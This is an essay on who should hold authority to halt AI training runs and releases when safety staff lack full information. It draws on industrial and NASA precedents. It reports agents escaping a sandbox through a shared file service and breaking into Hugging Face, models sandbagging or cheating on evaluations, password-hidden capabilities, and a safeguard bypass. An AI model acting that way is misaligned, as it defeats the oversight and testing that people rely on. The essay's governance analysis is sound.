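# Stop authority for AI safety teams that lack full information about a release

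## What it means to stop a release, and what safety staff may not know

Stop authority is the power to halt a release, or some other activity, without first having to persuade anyone else. At companies that build the most capable AI models, the subject usually comes up when a new model is nearly ready, the company has set a launch date, and a safety employee has to say whether the release should go ahead. That person often answers without knowing everything the model can do, which tests colleagues ran, or what those tests found. People disagree about how much power to give someone in that position. Railways, factories and chemical plants had to settle versions of this question long before AI developers did.

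Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Thursday. On Tuesday, the safety lead has half-finished tests of the model's hacking ability, which have found nothing alarming so far. An outside evaluator has promised a report for the following week. Last Friday, engineers changed the filter that blocks dangerous requests, and the safety team has tested only the old one. This partial evidence neither shows that the release is dangerous nor rules out danger, and the missing results won't arrive by Thursday.

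### What a stop can still undo

What the safety lead could achieve by stopping the launch depends on which stage the model has reached. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes three stages: research, in which it trains and tests models inside sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments); internal deployment, in which employees use them for practical work; and external deployment. It requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It is better to split external deployment in two, making four stages, because a developer can give a model to a few chosen customers before giving it to everybody.

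A company loses the least when it stops during training. It loses time and computing power, but it can keep the unfinished model or delete it. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a switch OpenAI built for this stage. Each research job gets an identification number, and whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a monitoring system sends an instruction to end a job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every request for model output fails.

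All of that assumes the sandbox contains the model. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) got out onto the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that the model mainly responsible was a research model OpenAI had no plans to release. A right to stop only releases would therefore not have applied to it.

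Internal use gives the model access to much more. At OpenAI, according to 日本時事新聞, a model at this stage can access the internet, the staff's Slack messages, the company's source code and its internal infrastructure. The developer can still cut off its employees' access to the model, but it then has to work out what lasting effects the model has had, such as merged code or data sent to an outside address.

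Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used both kinds of external release at once in June 2026, as the law professor Oren Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026). It gave Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 was the same model with classifiers, programs that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A developer with a short list of customers knows whom to cut off and whom to question afterwards, although it can't take back what they have learned.

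After a general release, the developer can still switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it may not be able to do so for only some users. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for foreign nationals. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer shut the model off for everyone. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. Anyone who downloads them can also share them or retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The developer can do little more than take down its own download page and ask people to delete their copies. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that where nobody can reverse a decision, meaningful control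 exists only if someone can prevent or constrain it before its consequences become irreversible. If Thursday's launch makes the weights available to download, safety staff have only Tuesday and Wednesday to stop it.

### Advice, hold, veto and the power to restart

When a safety lead objects to a release, their job title often doesn't make clear whether they can stop it or only advise against it. Someone with an advisory role has the right to be heard before the decision but no power to block it. Rosenbacke and colleagues insist on distinguishing stopping a system from recommending a stop, requesting a delay or publishing concerns. Many formal arrangements give safety staff only an advisory role. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's policy, under which the evaluation team reports a worrying result to senior leadership, who make the go/no-go decision.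 The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that governs its most dangerous capabilities, set out a similar structure in which an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

That version may be out of date. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new one was on the way. In its November post, OpenAI wrote only that the advisory group may review its determinations and that the board committee may oversee them. This leaves unclear whether either body can refuse.

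A hold is a temporary stop that lasts until a stated condition is met, such as "no release until the outside evaluator has reported." "No release until the safety lead feels comfortable" hardly counts as a hold, because nobody else can tell when it has ended. A veto is a refusal that blocks the release unless a named higher body, such as the board, reverses it and so takes responsibility for the release. If the safety lead only advises against a release and the executives never respond, the model ships as scheduled, but a veto keeps blocking the release until it is reversed.

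Resume authority, the power to decide that stopped work may start again, is easy to forget and may matter as much as the rest of stop authority. If the safety lead can impose a hold and the head of product can lift it, the hold lasts only as long as the head of product allows. The conditions for restarting can be specific. After an agent in training got a message out to an external chatbot on 20 September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company looked for the cause and added blocks in two independent layers. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a classifier against the method of bypassing safeguards that had prompted the government's order. Government and company rules give little guidance on restarting. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that only seven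 had binding requirements about stopping and none fully set out when operation may resume.

### Four questions about any stop

Perez, who also studied some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping sound like an engineering problem, when much of it depends on rules and institutions. He breaks any stop down into four questions. What can people technically halt, at what point, how quickly, and with what damage from the halt itself? Who may halt it, and over whose objection? What evidence is enough to trigger a stop? Whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest one?

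The Fable 5 episode shows why he keeps the four questions separate. Anthropic could cut off access, which answered the technical question, if crudely, but the other three were unresolved. The company and the government disagreed about what evidence would justify stopping a service with hundreds of millions of users. It was unclear whether the decision belonged to a private firm, the state or both. The underlying question was who should have the last word on whether the model was safe.

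Rosenbacke and colleagues draw a coarser distinction, between technical control (whether anyone can actually monitor or stop the system) and institutional control (whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so). The 20 September incident illustrates the difference. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes after that, and the work stopped 2.5 hours later. Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November, halts a job within 35 seconds of the instruction but does not shorten the time before someone gives that instruction.

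### What the safety lead may not know

The gaps in the safety lead's knowledge on Tuesday differ in kind, and so do the ways of filling them.

Some of the missing information concerns the system's control authority, an engineering term for how far, how fast and how often a system can act on what it controls. For a model with access to tools, this depends on its skill and on the accounts, files and networks it can reach. The skill of OpenAI's Astra model, for example, was at first uncertain. On 18 August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Anyone who had to decide about Astra in the following two weeks had only partial evidence.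 By 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security holes and work out attacks on them, even in many systems with strong defences, without a human directing every stage.

People can also be wrong about what an AI system can reach. In the July incident, OpenAI meant its agents to be cut off from one another and from the internet. But they could write files to an internal service that supplied software components, and 日本時事新聞 describes how they used it to exchange messages and then to reach the internet. A safety lead who read the design documents would have wrongly believed that the agents could do neither.

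Safety staff may also lack information about a system's inputs, the sensors, data or instructions it acts on. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on the instructions of a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. Even with a complete list of the agent's permissions, safety staff would have missed this weakness unless they also knew that the agent identified its owner mainly by display name and the tone of the conversation.

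Safety staff may also not know what their own organisation has tested, found or changed. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. In the Thursday example, the engineers know they changed the filter, but the safety lead may not. More testing can reduce doubt about what a model can do, but it does not help when a finding is already in another team's records and somebody needs to pass it on.

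Even finished tests would leave some things unknown, because a model may behave differently when tested. Perez collects several results on this. In one demonstration, researchers trained a model to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password. Models have also sandbagged, meaning they deliberately failed dangerous-capability tests that could have kept them from being deployed. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that every frontier model it tested had attempted to cheat in evaluations and that none reliably acknowledged it. Sandbagging makes a model look weaker than it is, while cheating may make it look stronger, so the safety lead can't simply add a margin in one direction. Perez cautions that many of the scenarios are artificial, that models often suspect a test, and that nobody has measured how common such behaviour is in ordinary use.

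OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, treats a one-time measurement of capability as a lower bound, because better tools and prompting may later get more out of the same model. It also says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. These positions are in tension, because ruling that out requires an upper bound on capability. On at least some occasions, OpenAI has responded by treating a model as over the threshold whenever it could not show otherwise.

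### Missed stops and wrong stops

Someone who decides on partial evidence can let a dangerous release go ahead (a missed stop) or halt a safe one (a wrong stop). Perez finds both errors in one of the simplest stop devices, the red button beside an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell and got caught in an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. But anyone can also press the button for no reason, and the sudden halt can injure riders.

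With AI models it is harder to tell afterwards whether someone made an error, and which one. A missed stop may lead to a visible incident, but after any stop, right or wrong, the model is unavailable and no incident follows. Even the widely publicised Fable 5 withdrawal is hard to judge. The government cited a demonstrated way round the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but replied that this bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm.

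There are roughly three views on who should be able to stop a release. Some people would let anyone who sees a danger stop the work, since the person closest to a problem is often the first to notice it. Others would give a veto to an independent safety body, because they expect people responsible for the launch date to find reasons to keep it. A third group would have safety staff advise and executives decide, because executives have to weigh the risk against the company's other responsibilities. The three groups disagree about whether people can use this power well without knowing what the system controls or reads, and whether anyone will tell them. They also disagree about who must prove what when evidence is missing, how much evidence is enough, and whether people with the right to stop a release actually use it.

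## The view that anyone who sees a danger may stop the work

The case for letting anyone stop the work is that knowledge is scattered through an organisation. In the Thursday example, the engineers who changed the filter may be the only people who could notice that the safety team tested the old one. Under an ordinary chain of command, they would have to realise that this matters, find the right manager and persuade them before the launch, and any of those steps can fail. If an engineer can stop the launch directly, only one person has to notice that something is wrong.

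Some hospital staff already stop work when they see a danger. *Ethical, Medicolegal, and Organisational Pressures Shape Patient Safety at Hospital Interfaces*, a 2026 qualitative study from Romania, describes staff who interrupt a procedure when two things that should match do not, such as a label and a chart. "I stop and ask for confirmation," an intensive care nurse told the researchers. Laboratory staff withdrew samples before analysis because a specimen label disagreed with the collection register. In cardiology, someone checked when a patient had last taken an anticoagulant and prevented a double dose after a transfer. These are the participants' own accounts, and the errors they prevented never entered the incident system, so it is hard to know how many other pauses were unnecessary.

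The other argument for this view is that stopping the work can cost less than letting a problem continue. Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) recounts a visit to a Toyota plant, where a guide said that managers might have to choose between losing $1 million now by stopping the line and losing $10 million later. At those prices, a worwho stopped the line five times and was right only once would still have saved the company $5 million. The argument works best when a stop is short and local and somebody can quickly check whether it was necessary. Toyota designed its assembly lines for stops of this kind.

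### How Toyota's andon cord works

At Toyota, an *andon* is an illuminated board above the assembly line. A worker who notices a problem pulls a rope or presses a button, which lights a lamp showing where the problem is. Toyota expects workers to pull the rope even if they only suspect a problem, according to Lean Blog. The Systems Thinker (2010) mentions workers who pull it because they are a few seconds behind or have a doubt about any part of their operation.

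When a Toyota worker pulls the cord, the line keeps moving at first. According to Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), which draws on Jeffrey Liker and David Meier's *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*, a yellow light and an alarm call the team leader. The leader has perhaps 5 to 30 seconds before the line reaches its next "fixed position", the end of one complete work cycle. If the leader and the worker correct the problem in time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops. Otherwise, it stops at the fixed position. Gemba Academy's *Lean Manufacturing* explains that it also stops there if no leader comes.

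The delay gives the leader time to help and protects everyone else's work. The Lean Enterprise Institute's *Andon* points out that if the line could halt anywhere, it would interrupt other workers mid-task and might cause them to assemble something incorrectly. At first, a stop affects only one segment of the line, because small buffers between the segments, totaling no more than about ten minutes of work, keep the next segment supplied.

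The team leader can cancel a stop before it takes effect, but it is less clear who restarts a line that has already stopped. Toyota states only that work won't resume until someone has resolved the problem. The Systems Thinker describes an escalation that could eventually bring the plant manager to the spot. When the line restarts, an alarm sounds, and the workers need a little time to get back in sync.

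Popular accounts of Toyota's andon cord often leave out the delay between a pull and the line stopping. According to Toyota UK's *Andon*, a pull automatically halts production, but when a reader queried this, the company replied that the team leader first has a period of time to deal with the problem. That period matters to anyone copying the system because it lets a worker act on a suspicion. Most mistaken pulls lead only to a short visit from the leader, who can look at the part and say that it is fine. But if nobody responds, the line stops, so a manager can't defeat the warning by ignoring it. When safety staff can only advise, the work continues if nobody responds.

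Letting anyone stop the work depends on someone responding quickly. A plant described on Lean Blog after a 2012 visit had roughly one team leader for every eight workers, and Liker and Meier advise companies not to introduce the cord until they have people to answer it. Lean Blog contrasts the plant with a hospital that sent its "stop the line" calls to an email inbox or a phone that sometimes went to voicemail.

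Pulling the cord also carries a personal risk. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) observes that a worker who pulls it puts their own name to what may be a false alarm, while one who lets a doubtful part pass goes home at the same time whether or not the part is defective. Toyota relies on its team leaders to react well, while US offshore regulators have tried to address the same problem by law.

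### The US offshore rule

In April 2013, three years after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the US Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement required offshore oil and gas operators to give their workers stop-work authority. The terms are in *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, 30 CFR 250.1930 and 250.1931, and the bureau has not changed them since.

Everyone who works on a facility, including contractors, may stop work or decline a task when there is an "imminent risk or danger". The phrase covers anything in the workplace that "could reasonably be expected" to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge of the job must make sure it stops in a safe and orderly way. The operator's procedures must let people use this authority without fear of reprisal.

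So a worker does not have to prove that an accident is about to happen. Someone who smells gas can reasonably expect an explosion, even if the smell turns out to come from a harmless spill. The drafters evidently foresaw such mistakes, because they allowed work to resume on a finding that the danger has passed or that it "does not exist". Ken Hurwitz, a lawyer who represents oil and gas companies, notes that the bureau also declined to require that the risk be significant. The harm still has to be serious and the danger imminent, so general unease about a contractor's record would not be enough.

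Hurwitz also points out that workers have a responsibility, as well as a right, to stop dangerous work. He thinks this leaves open whether someone could be legally liable for failing to stop the work. The responsibility may also make stopping easier, since a worker can tell an annoyed supervisor that the rule left them no choice.

Only the person with ultimate work authority can restart the work. Each operator must name this person, who has the power to make final decisions about activities on the facility. That person must determine that imminent danger does not exist or no longer exists, and must record the decision to resume in writing as soon as practicable. Everyone must know who holds this authority at all times, including when it changes hands. When several facilities work together, one person holds it for all of them. Hurwitz suggests that the immediate supervisor might have been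 a more logical choice, but he thinks the bureau erred on the side of caution by choosing someone with broader responsibilities. A worker can stop a job on reasonable suspicion, but the holder of ultimate work authority can restart it without that worker's agreement.

People might abuse the right to stop work. According to Hurwitz, no company raised the possibility of disruption or of misuse by disgruntled employees when the bureau consulted on its draft. This doesn't prove that misuse is rare, but it is some evidence, because the companies would have borne the losses.

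### A stop right for AI staff

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes something similar for AI. She imagines that the US government has taken over the development of AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks) and runs it as a single project. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run at once if they suspected an extreme and imminent risk. They would instruct a designated point of contact, whose job would be to carry out the halt. Senior staff would take turns in this post and would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

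The person who called the halt would then have to justify it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that they report to the project's compliance and risk-monitoring teams within the hour. If those teams found the threat credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would decide whether to resume if nobody had settled the matter at a lower level. Although a suspicion would be enough to stop training, the technical teams would have to give the board a safety case before it restarted, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

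Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that someone might use safety as a pretext for sabotage. As an alternative, she suggests that worried staff could submit pause requests, which the compliance or risk-monitoring team would have to review within a short period. Employees would then have only an advisory role, but they would be promised a quick answer. Whether the review would be fast enough depends on how quickly people could lose control of a model. Hastings-Woodhouse considers it speculative, but hard to rule out, that an AI system could improve itself to far beyond human ability within hours or minutes. She concludes that the most cautious policy is to let all staff pause a run immediately, and she expects that requiring senior approval after an hour would limit the damage a saboteur could do. A project that preferred pause requests could borrow from Toyota and have the run stop automatically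 whenever the reviewers missed their deadline.

Some of her precedents support the proposal better than others. She cites training that teaches junior aircrew to be assertive, which helps them to be heard but does not by itself give them stop authority. She says Toyota's cord causes an automatic stop, but leaves out the team leader's chance to prevent it. She says federal law does not contain stop-work authority as such, and relies on court rulings that protect an individual's right to refuse dangerous work. She rightly cautions that such a right would not let anyone halt a whole project. The offshore rule is a better precedent than the ones she uses, because it also lets a worker stop other people's work.

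No AI developer appears to have announced that all its staff may stop a training run or a release, although a company could have such a rule without publishing it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, finds that developers instead promise to halt development or deployment if a model reaches a capability threshold before the right safeguards are ready. Publicly known halts also tend to come from the company as a whole. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI said that it was pausing parts of its work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, pausing a single training run is technically simple, but getting the right permissions would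 slow it down. Developers would have to decide who may order a pause.

### How well the idea carries over to a release

Workers on a drilling rig can often see, hear or smell a danger, and so can the supervisor who comes to check. A safety lead with half-finished hacking tests has scores that experts may interpret differently, and no colleague can settle the matter quickly. The offshore definition also fits awkwardly, because it would be hard to call a danger imminent when the harm might come months after release, once a stranger finds a way to misuse the model.

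Some problems at an AI developer are still easy to see. An engineer who knows the filter changed on Friday and then reads a safety report about the old one has found a mismatch much like the one the laboratory staff found by comparing a label with a register. So has anyone who notices traffic leaving a sandbox that should have no internet connection. A colleague could probably confirm either within an hour. Letting anyone stop the work suits such cases much better than it suits disagreements about how dangerous a capability is, where a junior engineer may have no better information than the people who want to go ahead.

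A release is also one large decision, whereas an assembly line repeats the same small jobs all day, so giving many people the right to stop it is more of a problem. If 300 employees each had an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly stopping a given safe release, about 95 percent of safe releases would be wrongly stopped at least once. Employees talk to one another, so their mistakes aren't independent, but the risk still tends to grow with the number of people. Toyota can tolerate frequent false alarms because most of them never stop the line. A delayed launch can cost a company far more, and the engineer who delayed it will be much more conspicuous than a worker who lit a lamp.

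Training and internal use are more like an assembly line than a release is, because the work is continuous and the developer can stop one job while the others carry on. This makes Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, which concerns training runs, easier to defend than the same right over releases. A developer can also divide a release into smaller steps. If it first gives the model to a few customers, or releases it without access to software tools, an employee's stop only has to block the next step.

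Defenders of a broad stop right can answer much of this by proposing short stops. Any employee could impose a hold of, say, 24 hours if they wrote down what they had seen and what would resolve it. The hold would expire unless a named person or committee confirmed it. In the Thursday example, an engineer could impose a hold on Wednesday evening, and the safety team could spend the next day testing the new filter. If the filter worked, the launch would be a day late. To prevent an endless series of holds, the company could refuse a second one on the same grounds. A day's delay is a small loss when the developer is about to publish a model's weights, because it can never recall them.

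The weak point is that the hold expires after a day, so managers can get their way by not responding. When nobody responds to a worker's stop at Toyota or on an oil rig, the work stays stopped. It would be safer to keep the hold in force until the named person answered in writing, which would also give the company a strong reason to make sure the answer came quickly.

Even then, a short hold only allows time for questions people can answer quickly. The outside evaluator in the Thursday example won't report until the following week, so someone would have to decide whether to extend the hold. If that person is the executive who set the launch date, the engineer may gain no more than a day.

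## The view that an independent safety body should hold a veto

An executive who has promised a launch date has reasons to end a hold. A delay costs money immediately, everyone in the company can see it, and it counts against whoever promised the date. The harm from a bad release may never happen, or it may come months later and fall mostly on people outside the company. Even an honest executive in that position could read a half-finished test as good news.

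A company's interests can differ from the public's even when its leaders read the evidence perfectly. Suppose that waiting a week would cost the company $10 million and would remove a 2 percent chance of an accident costing $1 billion. The expected loss from the accident is $20 million, so waiting is worthwhile overall. But if the company would bear only a fifth of the accident's cost, its own expected loss is $4 million, and it does better by launching.

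People who favour an independent veto conclude that the power to stop a release should belong to someone whose pay, budget and superior do not depend on the launch. Securing only one of these isn't enough, because a safety lead with a guaranteed salary can still lose their testers if the head of product controls the budget. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and funding checks software whose failure could endanger astronauts. NASA applies a similar idea to engineering decisions in general.

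### NASA's technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its seven crew members. The board that investigated the accident objected that the managers responsible for the shuttle's cost and schedule could also waive its technical requirements. It recommended an independent engineering authority that would own those requirements, have sole power to waive them and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

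NASA tried one version of this, then in 2006 moved to the arrangement it has broadly kept since. Project and programme managers are responsible for cost, schedule and results. Alongside them, NASA appoints individuals as technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. These authorities report through their own chain of command to the agency's chief engineer, head of safety and chief medical officer, and their funding comes from outside the projects they check. The two chains meet only near the top of NASA, under the Administrator.

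Technical authorities can refuse to waive a requirement or to agree that a remaining safety risk is acceptable. The project manager must also formally accept the risk, and if it threatens human life, the people who would face it, such as the astronauts, must consent. An AI developer can't copy that last step because it has no way to ask everyone a model might harm.

NASA also has a formal dissent process open to people without any special authority. Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or ask higher management to review it. If they ask for a review, the two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. They send this document to the next level of management and notify the level above that. If there is no time to do this first, they can present the case orally and write it up afterwards. The dissenter receives the decision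 in writing and can appeal it, level by level, as far as the Administrator.

The joint document would help an AI developer. In the Thursday example, the engineers and the safety lead would have to agree on which filter the safety team had tested, and would probably discover that it was the old one.

NASA lets a project manager go ahead "at risk" while a dispute is unresolved, provided that the next level of management knows. During most of a spacecraft's development, the main danger is that engineers will have to redo some work. If an AI developer went ahead at risk with publishing a model's weights, a later decision against release couldn't undo it. A company that borrowed NASA's process would need to forbid going ahead at risk with any step it couldn't reverse.

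NASA's Administrator can overrule the agency's safety officials. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded "no-go" for a flight of the shuttle Discovery, because foam might break off its fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, though one safe flight is little evidence of whether the risk was acceptable. Griffin was also responsible for NASA's schedule, which gave him reasons to launch. The process did ensure that he knew about the objections and took personal responsibility for overruling them.

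### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI gave a similar power to a committee of its directors, the Safety and Security Committee. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was a member when the committee was formed in May 2024. That September, the committee became independent and Altman left it, as OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the independent committee. The other members were the chief executive of Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony.

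The committee and the full board could together oversee launches and delay a release "until safety concerns are addressed". This amounts to a hold, but OpenAI didn't say who decides when the concerns have been addressed, or whether the committee could delay a release if the rest of the board wanted to go ahead.

OpenAI settled some of this in October 2025, when it turned its business into a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, negotiated terms before agreeing not to oppose the change. The committee belongs to the Foundation and can require safeguards, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he may observe the company's board meetings. On safety and security questions, the company's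 directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

On paper, the committee has stop authority over releases. These terms are stronger than OpenAI's November 2026 post, which mentions only that a board committee may oversee determinations. They probably also matter more, since a company can rewrite its own safety policy more easily than it can abandon commitments to two state governments. However, the express power to halt covers releases, so it might not have applied to the research model mainly responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

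The committee is only partly independent. When OpenAI restructured, most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The committee depends on the company for information, too. Under the 2024 arrangements, company leadership briefs it on the safety evaluations for major releases, although it also receives technical reports and meets representatives of the safety teams. In the Thursday example, an executive could truthfully tell the committee that the hacking tests had found nothing alarming so far. Unless somebody mentioned the new filter, the committee would have little reason to use its power.

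### A supervisor whom the developer cannot dismiss

Rosenbacke and colleagues want someone outside the company to have stop authority. As far as they can see, no AI developer has described who outside it can stop anything. They propose a supervisory team that works inside each developer with the same access as an employee. Participating developers would pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no company would pay its own supervisors. The person with stop authority would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them.

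The supervisor would raise a concern first with a named senior person at the developer, then with the board and finally with the independent body. Each step would have a time limit. If the concern remained, the supervisor could halt any of three actions on a published list: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated capability level, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox.

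Rosenbacke and colleagues model their proposal on bank supervision, in which supervisors ask questions, issue warnings and then give orders. By their account, supervisors use the milder powers a thousand times for every use of the strongest. A range of powers is useful when evidence is partial. A supervisor whose only power was to ban a release might hesitate to act on a moderate doubt, and executives who knew this could ignore the doubt.

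The proposal would also have the developer publish two times for each new generation of models: how long it took to build, from the start of training until it was ready for release, and how long an independent team took to review it. The independent body would define what counts as a completed review before the review began. The supervisor would eventually measure both times itself, because a developer could start timing the build late or declare the review finished early. Comparing the two is meant to reveal "review debt", which builds up when a developer trains or releases its next model before people have properly assessed what they found in the last one. A review that takes longer than the build does not show that a model is dangerous.

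Each developer would also commit in advance to what it must finish before the next step. In the Thursday example, the developer might have stated a month earlier that it would not launch without complete hacking tests and a test of the current filter. The safety lead could then point to two unmet conditions on Tuesday instead of arguing about how worrying the gaps were. People would still have to decide what counts as a complete test, as Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge.

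None of this exists yet, and the proposal would introduce it in stages. A developer could begin next week by publishing who holds each power, recording its decisions and reporting the two clocks. The supervisor's stop would come later, by contract, and would take effect only once a set number of developers had signed, so that the first to sign would not have to slow down alone. A developer facing an expensive stop could still withdraw from the contract or move its work elsewhere, so the authors think a lasting version needs legislation. Three of them work on tools for reviewing such decisions and disclose this interest.

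### Evaluators, auditors and a government block

AI companies have so far accepted more outside scrutiny without giving outsiders a veto. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to hosting embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations with ongoing, employee-like access. They would verify that the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei wrote that such evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

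Embedded evaluators might well have noticed Friday's change to the filter, but they could not have stopped Thursday's launch. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors have guaranteed funding, increasingly strong powers and, ultimately, the ability to freeze a product or block a dividend, none of which is in Amodei's plan.

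The White House Accord on Super Intelligence doesn't appear to give any independent body a veto over releases. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary, one-page document on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee this work. According to the main clauses quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the committee is to receive reports and "ensure any issues identified are remediated", but none of the quoted clauses gives the committee or the auditor the power to block a release. A company could still give its committee that power, as OpenAI had already done.

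The accord also leaves the choice of auditor largely to the companies. It sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from Enron while approving its accounts, as a warning about auditors who depend on the company they check.

A government with the legal power to block releases could stop one even if the company disagreed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei called for such a power in June 2026, together with mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft of Anthropic's proposed legislation. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over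 $1 billion* (2026), a block would require a threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These figures define how severe the harm must be, but a regulator with partial evidence would also need to know how likely it must be.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei's 30 November essay proposed a law requiring tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders. The law could also stop a company from training or deploying a model if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Amodei argued that voluntary commitments are too weak because a single company that backs out can endanger the public.

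This power doesn't exist yet either. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected its prospects to improve when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but noted that the White House might resist. Some critics want more, including Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on AI that is too powerful for people to control.

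### The June 2026 order

The US government had already stopped a release with an order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came in a Commerce Department letter on 12 June, two days after Amodei first called for a government block. It barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from accessing the two models.

Anthropic and the administration's defenders gave different accounts of what led to the order, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced both. David Sacks, an investor who appeared to be giving the administration's side, wrote that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Mowshowitz and others assumed the partner was Amazon. According to Sacks, the government asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only after he refused. Sacks argued that if the safeguards failed, people who should not have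 Mythos 5's hacking abilities would get them.

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the government's concern. It called the bypass narrow because the demonstration it had seen turned up only a few minor, known security holes, which it said other public models could find without a bypass. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal bypass, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had never claimed that narrower bypasses were impossible to find.

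Both sides agreed that a bypass existed but disagreed about how much more harm it let someone do than they could already do with other models on sale. The government didn't publish the evidence that might have settled this. Mowshowitz believed Anthropic's account of the bypass, but he had no inside information.

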